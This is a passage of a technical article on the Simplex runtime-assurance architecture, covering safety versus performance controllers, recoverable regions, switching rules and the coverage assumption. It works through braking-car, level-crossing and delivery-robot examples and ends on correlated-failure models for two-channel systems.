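# Performance and safety controllers: whether the two together cover every situation, and how to decide which should take over

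## The two-controller design and the safety argument behind it

A controller is the part of a machine that reads measurements, such as a car's speed or an aircraft's altitude, and turns them into commands for motors, brakes or valves, usually many times a second. Machines that can hurt people often have two. The performance controller handles ordinary operation well, but nobody can prove that it always behaves safely. The safety controller is less capable, but engineers can verify it, meaning they can show that it keeps the machine out of danger under stated conditions. A switch monitors the machine and selects which controller's commands take effect. The best-known example is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking an unverified component while it runs and overriding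 it when necessary. The performance controller is also called the "advanced", "complex" or "primary" controller, and the safety controller the "baseline", "backup" or "high-assurance" controller.

The capable controller, such as a neural network that steers or a planner that weighs comfort and fuel against speed, can behave in too many ways for a proof to cover, and it may change with every software update. Testing is not a practical substitute for proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that civil aviation demands stringent evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours.

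The safety controller avoids most of this because its proof can ignore comfort, fuel and arrival time. The proof gets no harder as the performance controller grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they update the performance controller. But a car that can only stop can't reach its destination, so the design needs both controllers. Hobbs and colleagues intend the arrangement to raise confidence in a system, and they caution that designers still need some grounds for trusting the performance controller itself.

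Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then check whether the result is in order, which takes a single pass. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and usually quick.

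This kind of check after the fact does not work for a moving machine, because a car cannot undo a movement the way a computer can discard a badly sorted list. It is also often unclear whether a given steering command is "correct". Sha's switch therefore rejects any command that might take the machine beyond the point where the safety controller can stabilise it, and accepts every other command without checking whether it is correct.

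### The braking car and the recoverable region

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its safety controller only brakes, at 8 m/s². Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. This car therefore stops in 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. The safety controller prevents a collision if the obstacle is more than 25 metres away when braking starts, but not if it is closer.

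All the combinations of speed and distance from which braking still works make up the recoverable region of this safety controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, who use the same formula for a small wheeled rover, give the general definition. Write s for the state of the machine, β(s) for the safety controller's command in that state, f(s, β(s)) for the state one time step later, and U for the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable region R is the largest set with two properties:

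- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R;
- R contains no state in U.

So from anywhere in the region the safety controller keeps the machine in the region, and nothing in the region is a crash.

A machine can reach a state where no accident has happened yet but one can no longer be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but certainly will. Switching to the safety controller just before an accident can therefore be too late. Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, list the requirements for the switch: the faulty controller must be removed before the machine reaches a forbidden state, the safety controller must be able to control the machine from the state it is in at that point, and the path that follows must stay within bounds and settle.

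The region also depends on which safety controller is used. At 20 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, a controller that can only brake can no longer avoid a collision, but one that can also swerve into an empty lane may still be able to.

### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with sensing. Suppose the car measures a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 27.5 metres, and the performance controller proposes holding that speed. The monitor, the part of the switch that judges the proposal, then predicts where this command would leave the car at the end of the cycle. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, put a cycle for safe driving at about a tenth of a second, in which this car covers 2 metres. The predicted gap is therefore 25.5 metres. The car would need 25 metres to stop from there, so the switch passes the command on.

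The switch's decision depends on the command as well as the state. If the performance controller had commanded an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car would have ended the cycle at 20.3 m/s with slightly less than 25.5 metres to go, and it needs nearly 25.8 metres to stop from that speed. The switch would have replaced the command with full braking. One cycle later, it also rejects a command to hold the speed, because that would shrink the gap from 25.5 metres to 23.5, and the car needs 25 to stop. The safety controller therefore takes over at 25.5 metres and stops the car half a metre short of the obstacle.

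Hobbs and colleagues write this check as a six-line algorithm, and the proof that it works is hardly longer. If the car is in the recoverable region now, the switch accepts a command only when it predicts that the next state will also be in the region. Otherwise it applies the brakes, which by definition keep the car in the region. In both cases the car is still in the region when the next cycle begins, so the same argument applies to every later cycle. The proof doesn't depend on how the performance controller works, so the same switch can be used with a neural network, a buggy program or a human being. It does assume that the car starts inside the region and that the sensors and the prediction are right.

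For a car approaching a wall, the monitor can use a formula to check whether a state is recoverable. A machine with many interacting parts may have no known formula of this kind. The monitor can instead simulate the safety manoeuvre from the predicted state, and accept the command only if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a condition that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. The longer the simulated manoeuvre, the more an error in the measurements or the model distorts the result.

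Descriptions of the classical design disagree about what happens after the safety controller takes over. According to Phan and colleagues, the safety controller in traditional Simplex keeps control forever. According to Sifakis and Harel, the system moves to a fail-safe state and shuts down. The difference is slight for the braking car, which ends at a standstill either way, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Newer designs return control to the performance controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" switches, which return control as soon as the violation clears, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or a human decision. Phan and colleagues propose simulating the performance controller some steps ahead and returning control only if no new takeover would follow.

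A design can switch between the two controllers, filter the performance controller's commands, or blend the commands of both. A switch lets only one controller act at a time, so the car either follows the performance controller or brakes at 8 m/s². A filter computes the command nearest to the proposed one that still keeps the machine safe, so the car might start braking lightly well before the 25-metre mark. A filter may have no separate safety controller, because it searches over every command the machine can execute. Blending takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the safety controller as danger approaches. The ride is smoother, but the proof for the safety controller does not carry over to the average. For example, an equal mix of holding speed and full braking slows the car at 4 m/s², at which it needs 50 metres to stop, and an equal mix of swerving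 left and swerving right sends it straight ahead.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

The Simplex architecture began as a response to factories' fear of changing their software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that had improved a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The real plant never adopted the change because the last attempt to modify its control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want to risk another.

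The usual protection, three computers that run identical software and vote, made software upgrades harder to carry out safely. If engineers upgraded one computer, the other two outvoted it and the improvement had no effect. If they upgraded two and the new software had a bug, the two faulty computers outvoted the third. Sha and colleagues proposed pairing components that behave differently but both meet the essential requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A new controller could then run on the real machine while a trusted one stood ready to take over.

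In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bug they liked. According to the report, their changes could make the control better but never worse, though it gives no measurements. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. Sha also sees the principle in the Boeing 777, whose new and elaborate flight-control software is backed by a second controller derived from the control laws of the older 747. In his account, the new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the old laws can stabilise it.

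It matters that the second controller is simple, not just different from the first. The slides on Sha's 2001 article give a model in which software of complexity C, built with effort E, runs without failure with probability e^(−C/E). With ten units of effort per unit of complexity, a team that writes a single program gets a reliability of 0.90. If the team divides the same effort equally among three programs that vote, each program has a reliability of only 0.74 and the vote reaches 0.83. Voting matches the single program only at about 22 units of effort per unit of complexity, and even that assumes that the three programs fail independently, which nobody knows how to ensure. Concentrating the effort on one simple core avoids dividing it. The model is crude, but it shows why Sha did not rely on diversity alone.

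Neural networks came into the design early, first in the switch. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, used them to estimate from which states each controller would remain stable and how well it would perform. The paper gives sufficient conditions for the stability of the whole system, but the placement is unusual because the switch is normally one of the parts that engineers verify. More commonly, a neural network serves as the performance controller. The slides on Sha's article already name neural networks as a technology for that controller, and Phan and colleagues built their version around this arrangement.

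They also retrain the network while the safety controller is in charge, and they compared two ways to train a network behind a switch. They trained networks to balance a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms and a million time steps for each. In the first arrangement, whenever the network proposed an unrecoverable action, the safety controller's action replaced it and also served as the training example. In the second, the network's own action went into the training data with a heavy penalty. On 1,000 random starting positions, the networks from the first arrangement proposed unrecoverable actions in every trial, and those from the second in none. This is only one toy problem, but it suggests that a network whose mistakes are corrected without penalty may keep making them, and so may rely on the switch far more than its designers expect.

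### Sifakis and Harel's case for a hybrid

Sifakis and Harel propose the two-controller design because they find the alternatives inadequate. Traditional engineering, which derives a system from written requirements and models, worked well for aircraft and railways, but they consider open environments too complex for it. Machine learning that covers everything from sensor to steering wheel handles the complexity better, but offers no rigorous way to validate the result. They therefore recommend hybrid design, which combines learned components with model-based ones and gives up some performance for trustworthiness.

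They argue for doing part of the safety work at run time because hazards are numerous and hard to predict. The established method is to list every hazard in advance and build a mechanism to detect it, isolate it and recover from it. But one catalogue they cite has 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and many dangers on the road depend on the whims of people and animals. A run-time monitor instead checks a few essential properties, such as the distance to the car in front, and doesn't have to determine why the cars are too close. When a property fails, a trusted system replaces the untrusted one and provides some minimal service. The untrusted system regains control when the monitor finds that it has recovered.

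They warn that detecting a violation is useless unless it happens early enough for the trusted system to mitigate the hazard, and that working out what counts as early enough takes a deeper analysis of how the machine moves. They also require engineers to build the trusted parts from models and validate them, which is in some tension with their claim that models are inadequate for the open road. The best reply in their paper is that established control theory can usually handle short-term goals, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, while manoeuvres such as overtaking or crossing an intersection are the hard part. So the design depends on having a safe short-term action to fall back on, and a car halfway across a junction may not have one.

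### The four premises

Put generally, the claim that two controllers and a switch make a safe system depends on four premises.

1. In every situation the system meets, at least one of the two controllers acts safely.
2. The switch identifies a controller that is safe in that situation.
3. It does so while that controller can still succeed.
4. The transfer of control does no harm of its own.

If all four premises hold, a safe controller is in charge whenever it matters. The classical design satisfies the first three by never letting the machine leave the recoverable region, so the safety controller is always a safe choice. Premise 1 is less strict, because it allows for situations in which braking would be dangerous, such as when a lorry is close behind, provided that the performance controller handles them.

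If premise 1 is false, the system will sooner or later face a situation in which both controllers fail, and a better switch would not help. The car's performance controller might not recognise an obstacle that has just fallen onto the road 20 metres ahead, while its safety controller needs 25 metres to stop. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can also change a system's dynamics so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the car at only 5 m/s² instead of 8, it needs 40 metres to stop, and the proof that it can stop in 25 no longer applies.

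If premise 2 is false, a safe controller is available but the other one is in control. The switch may miss a danger and leave the performance controller in charge. It may also raise a false alarm and hand control to the safety controller, which only reduces performance if the safety controller is also safe in that situation, but can cause an accident if it isn't. A fault in the performance controller could also corrupt the switch, so Sha includes protection from such corruption among the properties engineers must verify.

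If premise 3 is false, the switch selects the right controller too late. In the 1995 design with three computers, Sha and colleagues prove that a leader is removed from control within two sampling periods of its fault becoming detectable. With sampling periods of 0.1 seconds, the delay is up to 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. If the car needed to start braking 25 metres from an obstacle and starts at 21, it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. Designers allow for such delays by adding a margin to the braking distance. They must also make sure that the safety controller gets processor time, for instance by giving it priority over a performance controller that uses too much.

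If premise 4 is false, the handover itself can do damage, even when the system picks a safe controller in good time. A controller that starts without data on the machine's recent behaviour can make the machine jerk. For planned upgrades, Sha and colleagues let the new controller run in the background, with its output ignored, until it settles. An emergency leaves no time for that, which is a reason to keep the safety controller running in the background all along. Rapid switching back and forth wears out actuators and can interrupt other equipment. Phan and colleagues hold that the rule for returning control to the performance controller does not affect safety, which is true in their model because transfers are instantaneous and carry no penalty. Engineers of real machines are more cautious. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-avoidance system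 ranked "do no harm" above "prevent collisions" in their requirements, and that the system must not begin its pull-up while the aircraft is refuelling in the air.

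## What the coverage assumption says, and where it breaks

The coverage assumption, the first of the four premises, is that in every situation at least one controller acts safely. In the strong version, the safety controller alone keeps the machine safe from every state the switch allows. In the weak version, each controller fails in some situations, but the two never fail in the same one. The classical Simplex design relies on the strong version. The weak version is more plausible for a car on a public road, but it supports far fewer conclusions.

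### The two versions in set notation

As before, s is the state of the machine, β(s) the safety controller's command, f(s, β(s)) the state one time step later, U the set of unsafe states and R the recoverable region. Let A be the set of states that the switch allows the machine to enter. Strong coverage means

A ⊆ R,

so the machine never leaves the recoverable region.

For the weak version, let X be the set of situations the machine will meet, P the situations in which the performance controller acts safely, and S those in which the safety controller does. Weak coverage means

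X ⊆ P ∪ S.

Neither P nor S has to contain all of X.

The strong condition does not include the performance controller, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires no guarantees from it. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) worked through a proof of strong coverage in Event-B, a method for building a model in stages and proving each stage consistent with the last. Their car must stop at a marked place on the hard shoulder, so the remaining distance must never fall below the braking distance. They require every control cycle to preserve this condition, and they assume the performance controller may do anything within physical limits. By attempting the proof, they arrived at the switching rule that the safety controller takes over if two cycles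 of full acceleration could break the condition.

Weak coverage guarantees only that a safe choice exists. To make that choice, the switch has to determine which controller is safe in the present situation, which requires a description of P. But P depends on the controller that nobody could verify. Weak coverage therefore brings back part of the work that engineers adopted the two-controller design to avoid.

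Evidence for weak coverage usually comes from tests. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) reports tests of hybrids that combine AI and traditional controllers. Some hybrids chose a controller according to the scenario, some averaged the two commands and some picked a controller at random. Choosing by scenario gave the best performance in most cases. Falsification tools, which search for inputs that make a system violate its requirements, found no such inputs for any of the hybrids. This result is encouraging, but it can hardly have depended on choosing the right controller, because the hybrids that switched at random passed too.

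### Why coverage at each moment is not enough

The weak condition does not define "acts safely". Suppose it means that the controller's next command does not cause an accident. The table describes a car near a railway level crossing. Its safety controller can only brake. Its performance controller drives well but detects too late that the traffic beyond the crossing has stopped.

| Situation | Next, if the performance controller acts | Next, if the safety controller acts |
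|---|---|---|
| Close lorry: a lorry follows too closely, well before the crossing | Approach | The lorry hits the car |
| Approach: slow enough to stop before the rails | On the rails | Waiting |
| Fast approach: too fast to stop before the rails | On the rails | On the rails |
| On the rails: a queue blocks the way and a train is coming | The train hits the car | The train hits the car |
| Waiting: at a standstill, with the barrier down | Waiting | Waiting |

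In each of the four rows other than "On the rails", at least one controller gets through the next step without an accident. But the performance controller drives from "Approach" straight into the gap, and both controllers do so from "Fast approach". A tester who examined the four situations one at a time would miss this and conclude that the two controllers cover them all.

Designers can find which situations are really safe by working backwards. They start with every situation that is not yet an accident. In each round, they cross out those from which both controllers lead to an accident or to a situation already crossed out, and they stop when a round changes nothing. Here they cross out "On the rails" in the first round, "Fast approach" in the second and nothing in the third. The safe situations are the ones that remain, "Close lorry", "Approach" and "Waiting".

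Write α(s) for the performance controller's command. In general, this procedure looks for the largest set K with two properties:

- K contains no state in U;
- for every s in K, at least one of f(s, α(s)) and f(s, β(s)) is also in K.

If the car starts in K and the switch always picks a controller that keeps it there, the car never has an accident. So weak coverage has to meet the condition A ⊆ K over time. Staying in K also limits the switch's choice. At "Approach", neither controller causes an immediate accident, but only the safety controller keeps the car in K.

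A stricter definition would avoid the gap. Suppose a controller acts safely only if it could keep control indefinitely without causing an accident. Each controller then has a region of states that the machine does not leave while that controller is in charge. If the switch always uses a controller whose region contains the current state, the machine stays inside the two regions combined. But this definition excludes "Close lorry", where braking causes a collision and the performance controller would eventually drive onto the rails. The car can still escape if the performance controller first pulls away from the lorry and the safety controller then brakes. The definition also requires a proof that the performance controller is safe over unlimited time, which engineers lack.

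Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even when each controller works from every state. Kloos and Majumdar give an example with two variables in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*. The old controller moves the state inwards along slowly shrinking circles, and the new one along slowly shrinking ellipses that are twice as wide as they are high. Either controller alone brings the system to rest. A safety rule forces a switch to the old controller whenever the state is about to cross a certain line. With naive switching at that line, the new controller carries the state outwards along the long side of an ellipse, the old one roughly preserves that distance, and the new one then carries it out further. In their simulation, the swings grow into the hundreds, but they stay within about ten under either controller alone.

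Their remedy is a minimum average time between switches, about 45 sampling periods in this example. It makes the system stable, but it cuts the new controller's share of the running time from 75% to 6%. According to Kloos and Majumdar, that 6% is about 80% of the most that any strategy with the same waiting rule could achieve.

### The braking car on ice

The car from the earlier example travels at 20 m/s, and its switch assumes that the brakes deliver 8 m/s², enough to stop in 25 metres. If the road is icy and the tyres allow only 2 m/s², the braking distance v²/(2a) is 400/4 = 100 metres.

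A stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead. The switch still assumes braking at 8 m/s², so it calculates a margin of 35 metres and leaves the performance controller in charge. But it is already too late to stop in time. Even if the car braked immediately, it would hit the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 2 × 60), which is about 12.6 m/s or 46 km/h. Because the switch waits until the gap has shrunk to 25.5 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

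Steering might still work. Suppose the next lane is empty, a sideways shift of 3 metres is enough to clear the obstacle, and the tyres also allow 2 m/s² sideways. If the car speeds up sideways for half of the shift and slows down for the other half, the manoeuvre takes 2√(3/2), or about 2.4 seconds, during which the car covers 49 metres. This is a rough estimate, since a real car may spin on ice. As grip falls, the braking distance grows faster than the distance needed to swerve. With a quarter of the grip, the braking distance quadruples while the swerving distance only doubles.

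So at 60 metres strong coverage is false, although the switch calculates a comfortable margin. Weak coverage may hold if the performance controller does steer, but only for another 11 metres, or about half a second. After that, there isn't enough room left to brake or swerve successfully. Making the switch more cautious can even cause the accident. With a large safety margin, it might take over at 60 metres and prevent a swerve that would have avoided the accident, even though it is already too late to brake.

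### States, conditions and scenarios

In the ice example, the speed and the gap are the same as on a dry road, and only the grip differs. It therefore helps to separate coverage of states, such as speeds and distances, from coverage of environmental conditions, such as grip, visibility or load, which change how the machine responds to a command. Together, the controllers must also cover scenarios, which are types of situation such as following a car in one lane, merging or crossing a junction. The scenario determines which other road users matter and which manoeuvres count as safe.

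Let λ be the current condition, Λ the range of conditions the designers allow, and R(λ) the recoverable region under λ. Strong coverage then requires A ⊆ R(λ) for every λ in Λ, so A must lie in the intersection of these regions. If the grip can be anything from 2 to 8 m/s², the intersection is the region for ice, where grip is lowest. A car travelling at 20 m/s must then stay at least 100 metres from any obstacle, even on dry asphalt. The alternative is to estimate the grip while driving and use the matching region, which makes safety depend on the estimate.

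Either way, engineers have to write down the range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract for each learned component that states its assumptions, including sensor quality, environmental conditions, delays and the operating domain (the conditions the system is meant for). When an assumption fails, the component should report an "unknown" or degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful result. The paper also places a Simplex layer underneath the learned components, and that layer has its own assumptions, such as the 8 m/s² figure.

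Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method from researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye and its parent Intel, deals with scenarios one by one. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, defines an RSS rule as a condition that a car can check immediately, paired with a "proper response", a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition holds. In a Simplex design, the switch checks the condition and the safety controller carries out the response.

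For a car following another in a single lane, the response is comfortable braking and the condition is a minimum gap:

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. The rear car's reaction time is ρ, and a is the acceleration it might apply during that time. The rear car then brakes comfortably at b, while the front car can brake at up to B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The formula assumes the worst case for both cars, with the rear car accelerating at a until it reacts and the front car braking at B.

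Hasuo quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. With these values, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle needs a gap of 6 + 0.09 + 53.05, or about 59.1 metres. The 60-metre gap would therefore satisfy the rule on ice as well, because the rule assumes half the braking available on a dry road, which is still twice what the ice allows.

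RSS also shows that coverage always depends on assumptions about other people. If other cars surround a car and close in, it cannot avoid a collision, whatever its controllers do. RSS excludes such cases by requiring everyone to follow principles such as "Don't cut in recklessly". It also excludes freak events, such as Hasuo's example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it dead. These exclusions are reasonable for deciding who is liable, but they don't make the excluded situations rare, and reckless cutting-in is much more common than freak events.

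Hasuo proves that a car with a list of rules never collides if, at every moment, either some rule's condition holds or the car is carrying out a rule's response that began while that rule's condition held. Making the list long enough is difficult because each scenario needs its own proof and the number of scenarios is huge.

A vehicle may have separate components for mission planning, guidance, navigation and basic steering. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that giving each component its own performance controller, safety controller and switch does not ensure the safety of the whole system, because the components interact. The paper again uses contracts to address this, requiring the guarantees of one component to establish the assumptions of another.

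### Adding verified controllers

Engineers can widen coverage by proving more about the safety controller they already have. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) notes that a safety controller may be safe in a larger set of states than its designers have proved, in which case a switch that relies on the proved set hands over control earlier than necessary. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a system that simulates the safety manoeuvre while running needs no advance proof about the safety controller, because it can always fall back on the last path it found to be safe.

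A safety controller with a larger recoverable region may no longer complete the task. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes the original Simplex architecture as having two controllers that performed the same task, one better than the other. Later designs enlarged the recoverable region, but their safety controllers only keep the system within safe limits.

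Another approach is to add more safety controllers. If two safety controllers have recoverable regions R₁ and R₂, the switch can allow every state in R₁ ∪ R₂, because the matching controller can take over in each region. Engineers have verified both, so the guarantee still doesn't depend on the performance controller. Hasuo mentions an extension of the car-following rule that permits much smaller gaps by adding swerving to braking.

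Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, placed one safety controller behind another in a car that has to change lanes twice among three other cars and stop at a given place on the hard shoulder. The first safety controller plans the whole manoeuvre, but its proof assumes that the other cars drive at constant speed. The second only brakes to keep the RSS distance from the car ahead, and it works even if the others change speed. They proved that the car avoids collisions and reaches its stopping place if the other cars keep a constant speed. If the other cars change speed, it still avoids collisions but may not reach that place.

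The crucial step in their proof is to show that whenever the first safety controller has to give up control, the state at that moment satisfies the starting condition of the second. This rules out a gap like the one at the level crossing. To ensure it, the switch checks the second controller's condition while the first is still driving, and before a lane change it also checks the condition for the new lane. Eberhart and colleagues also limit how often or how quickly control can pass back and forth, since the manoeuvre might otherwise never end. Their theorem still assumes that no other car hits the controlled car from behind, on the grounds that the controlled car would not be responsible for such a collision. The theorem therefore does not cover the "Close lorry" situation.

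The design had no collisions in simulation, with a research planner from Mazda as the performance controller. In one run, another car braked for half a second during the manoeuvre. The second safety controller took over and braked, the first regained control 3.5 seconds into the run, and the car merged in front of a neighbouring car as originally planned. When the other car braked for two seconds instead, merging in front was no longer safe, so the first safety controller merged the car behind. The number of runs isn't reported, so the simulations illustrate the proof more than they test it.

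*A hybrid controller for safe and efficient collision avoidance control* (Wang, Zheng, Sifakis and colleagues, 2021) uses separate policies for nominal and out-of-nominal conditions. Its performance controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises acceleration over a short stretch of the future. Its safety controller computes two speeds from the gap d to the car ahead: a target for normal traffic, based on gentle braking at 3 m/s², and an upper limit in case the car ahead stops dead, √(2ad), where a is 12 m/s². The switch takes the higher of the performance controller's speed and the normal target, but never exceeds the upper limit. The safety controller therefore also helps in ordinary driving, because its target is sometimes the more efficient one.

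The simulations covered nine patterns of driving by the car ahead, each ending in sudden braking. When that car braked at 12 m/s², the performance controller alone collided in two of the nine cases. At 8 m/s² it collided in one, and at 4 m/s² in none. The hybrid had no reported collisions. Its speed limit protects against anything the car ahead may do short of driving towards the follower, which is strong coverage of one kind of emergency. But the formula for the limit assumes braking at 12 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake even on a dry road. At a gap of 60 metres it permits about 38 m/s (137 km/h), but on the icy road the car could stop within that distance only from 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) or less. "Out-of-nominal" here means unusual behaviour by the car ahead, and an unusual road surface would make both policies fail.

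*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) combines several safety controllers with an estimate of the current conditions. Its example is a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. One safety controller drives at up to 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at up to 1.5 m/s and usually recovers sooner. The condition, λ, is the curvature of the path, which matters because a bend can make a recoverable error unrecoverable.

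Most of the work takes place before the robot drives. For each safety controller, they first prove that a robot inside some core region around the path will converge to the path at any permitted curvature. They then divide the possible errors in position and heading into cells, and the curvatures into narrow ranges. For each cell and range, a program computes bounds on every course the robot could take over 3.5 seconds. If all of these courses stay within 1 metre of the path and reach the core, the cell counts as safe. Otherwise the program splits the cell and tries again, up to a set limit. This takes about 100 minutes per controller on a laptop.

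While the robot drives, the switch estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for all of them. This set is at least as large as the set of cells that are safe for every curvature in Λ, so a robot on a gentle bend doesn't have to drive as if a sharp one might follow. The switch accepts the performance controller's command if the predicted state lies in a safe cell of at least one safety controller. Otherwise, it hands control to the most recent safety controller that met this condition.

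Each set-up was simulated 1,000 times with an idealised model, and the performance controller's steering was reversed for three seconds in each run. The robot always stayed within 1 metre of the path. On average, the switch intervened when the robot was 0.439 metres off the path with both safety controllers available, 0.406 metres with only the slower one, and 0.392 metres with only the faster one. Having both controllers therefore enlarged the operating region by about 3 centimetres compared with the slower one alone.

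In that idealised model, the switch had to predict only one control period ahead, or 0.05 seconds. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the robot strayed more than 3 metres with a one-period prediction, and the switch had to predict ten periods ahead to keep it within the limit. On the real robot, a one-period prediction let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. With a ten-period prediction, the robot stayed within the limit when either safety controller was used alone, but exceeded it three times, by up to 11 centimetres, when both were used together. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to moments when the faster controller took over directly during a recovery. Every set-up stayed within the limit only when the switch predicted 15 periods ahead, or 0.75 seconds.

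The combination that enlarged the operating region was the one that failed at ten periods. A longer prediction also makes the switch intervene earlier, which shrinks the region again. Jäger and colleagues measured the 3-centimetre gain only in the idealised simulation, so it is unclear whether any of it remains on the real robot. They chose the longer prediction by experiment, and the original proof doesn't cover the effects that made it necessary.

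The method is fast enough for a small robot. Over 81,749 decisions, the switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of a control period of 50 milliseconds. A real-time guarantee needs an upper bound, and the longest measured time isn't one, so the researchers call for further timing analysis. They also let a neural network that had learned from a human operator drive a real course three times, with a prediction over 12 control periods. The safety controllers intervened three times in total, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The proof covers only the curvatures that the designers chose in advance. Its parameters don't include grip, so an icy pavement would cause this robot the same trouble as the car.

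### Situations that no rule covers

No list of safety controllers will cover every situation a car can meet on an open road. Hasuo proposes using an incomplete list anyway. The switch enforces a rule wherever one applies, and otherwise "we just let the AC do its best" (the AC, or advanced controller, is the performance controller).

Even a partial list of rules is an improvement, as long as the switch correctly recognises which rule applies, because without any rules the performance controller would operate alone in every situation. A proved rule also stays proved, and Hasuo expects rules to remain useful for decades and the list to grow steadily. He concedes that an incomplete list is not enough to prove overall safety, and claims safety only for the scenarios the rules cover.

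The proposal has strong coverage where rules exist. It relies on the performance controller to handle every situation without a rule, which would give weak coverage there. But engineers are likely to write rules for common scenarios first, and a learned controller has also been trained mostly on those. Unusual scenarios may therefore be hard for both controllers, although the proposal leaves open how often both would fail together.

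Even in scenarios that have a rule, the safety claim depends on how the car enters them. An RSS response is safe only if it begins while its condition holds. Suppose the performance controller takes the car through a junction that has no rule, and the car comes out at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a stationary vehicle. The car-following rule now applies, but it requires 59 metres. Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the proper response ends in a collision, although full braking on a dry road would stop the car in 25. To exclude such cases, engineers would have to prove that the performance controller always leaves the junction in a state that satisfies the next rule, and if they could prove that, they would have little need to let it "do its best" there.

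## How likely it is that neither controller is safe

Nobody can show that the weak version of the coverage assumption holds without exception on an open road, but engineers can ask how often a car will meet an exception. Let x be the next situation the car meets. As before, P is the set of situations in which the performance controller acts safely, and S the set in which the safety controller does. The probability that neither is safe is

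g = Pr(x ∉ P ∪ S).

Even if the switch always chose correctly, the car would fail in a fraction g of situations. If a car meets ten situations an hour in which a wrong action could cause an accident, g = 10⁻⁶ means one failure in 100,000 hours of driving, and g = 10⁻⁴ means one in 1,000 hours.

Suppose tests show that each controller fails in one situation in a thousand. From these rates alone, g could be anywhere from 0, if the controllers never fail in the same situation, to 0.001, if they always fail together. Multiplying the rates gives 10⁻⁶, but this is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one controller's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails.

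### Why the failure rates cannot be multiplied

Some situations are harder than others, whoever designs the controller. Eckhardt and Lee built a model on this idea, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, summarise. It concerns programs that separate teams write for the same job. Write θ(x) for the probability that such a program fails in situation x, taken over all the programs the teams might have written. If two teams work without any contact, both of their programs fail in x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all situations, this gives

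Pr(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of one program. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is zero only if every situation is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than the product of their average failure rates.

For example, suppose that 1% of situations are hard, and that each program fails in a tenth of those, independently of the other, and nowhere else. Each program then fails in 0.1% of all situations, and the product of the two rates is one in a million. But both fail in a hundredth of the hard situations, which is one situation in 10,000, or 100 times the product. If the first program has failed, the situation must be hard, so the second has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%.

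Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that each has its own difficulty function:

Pr(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

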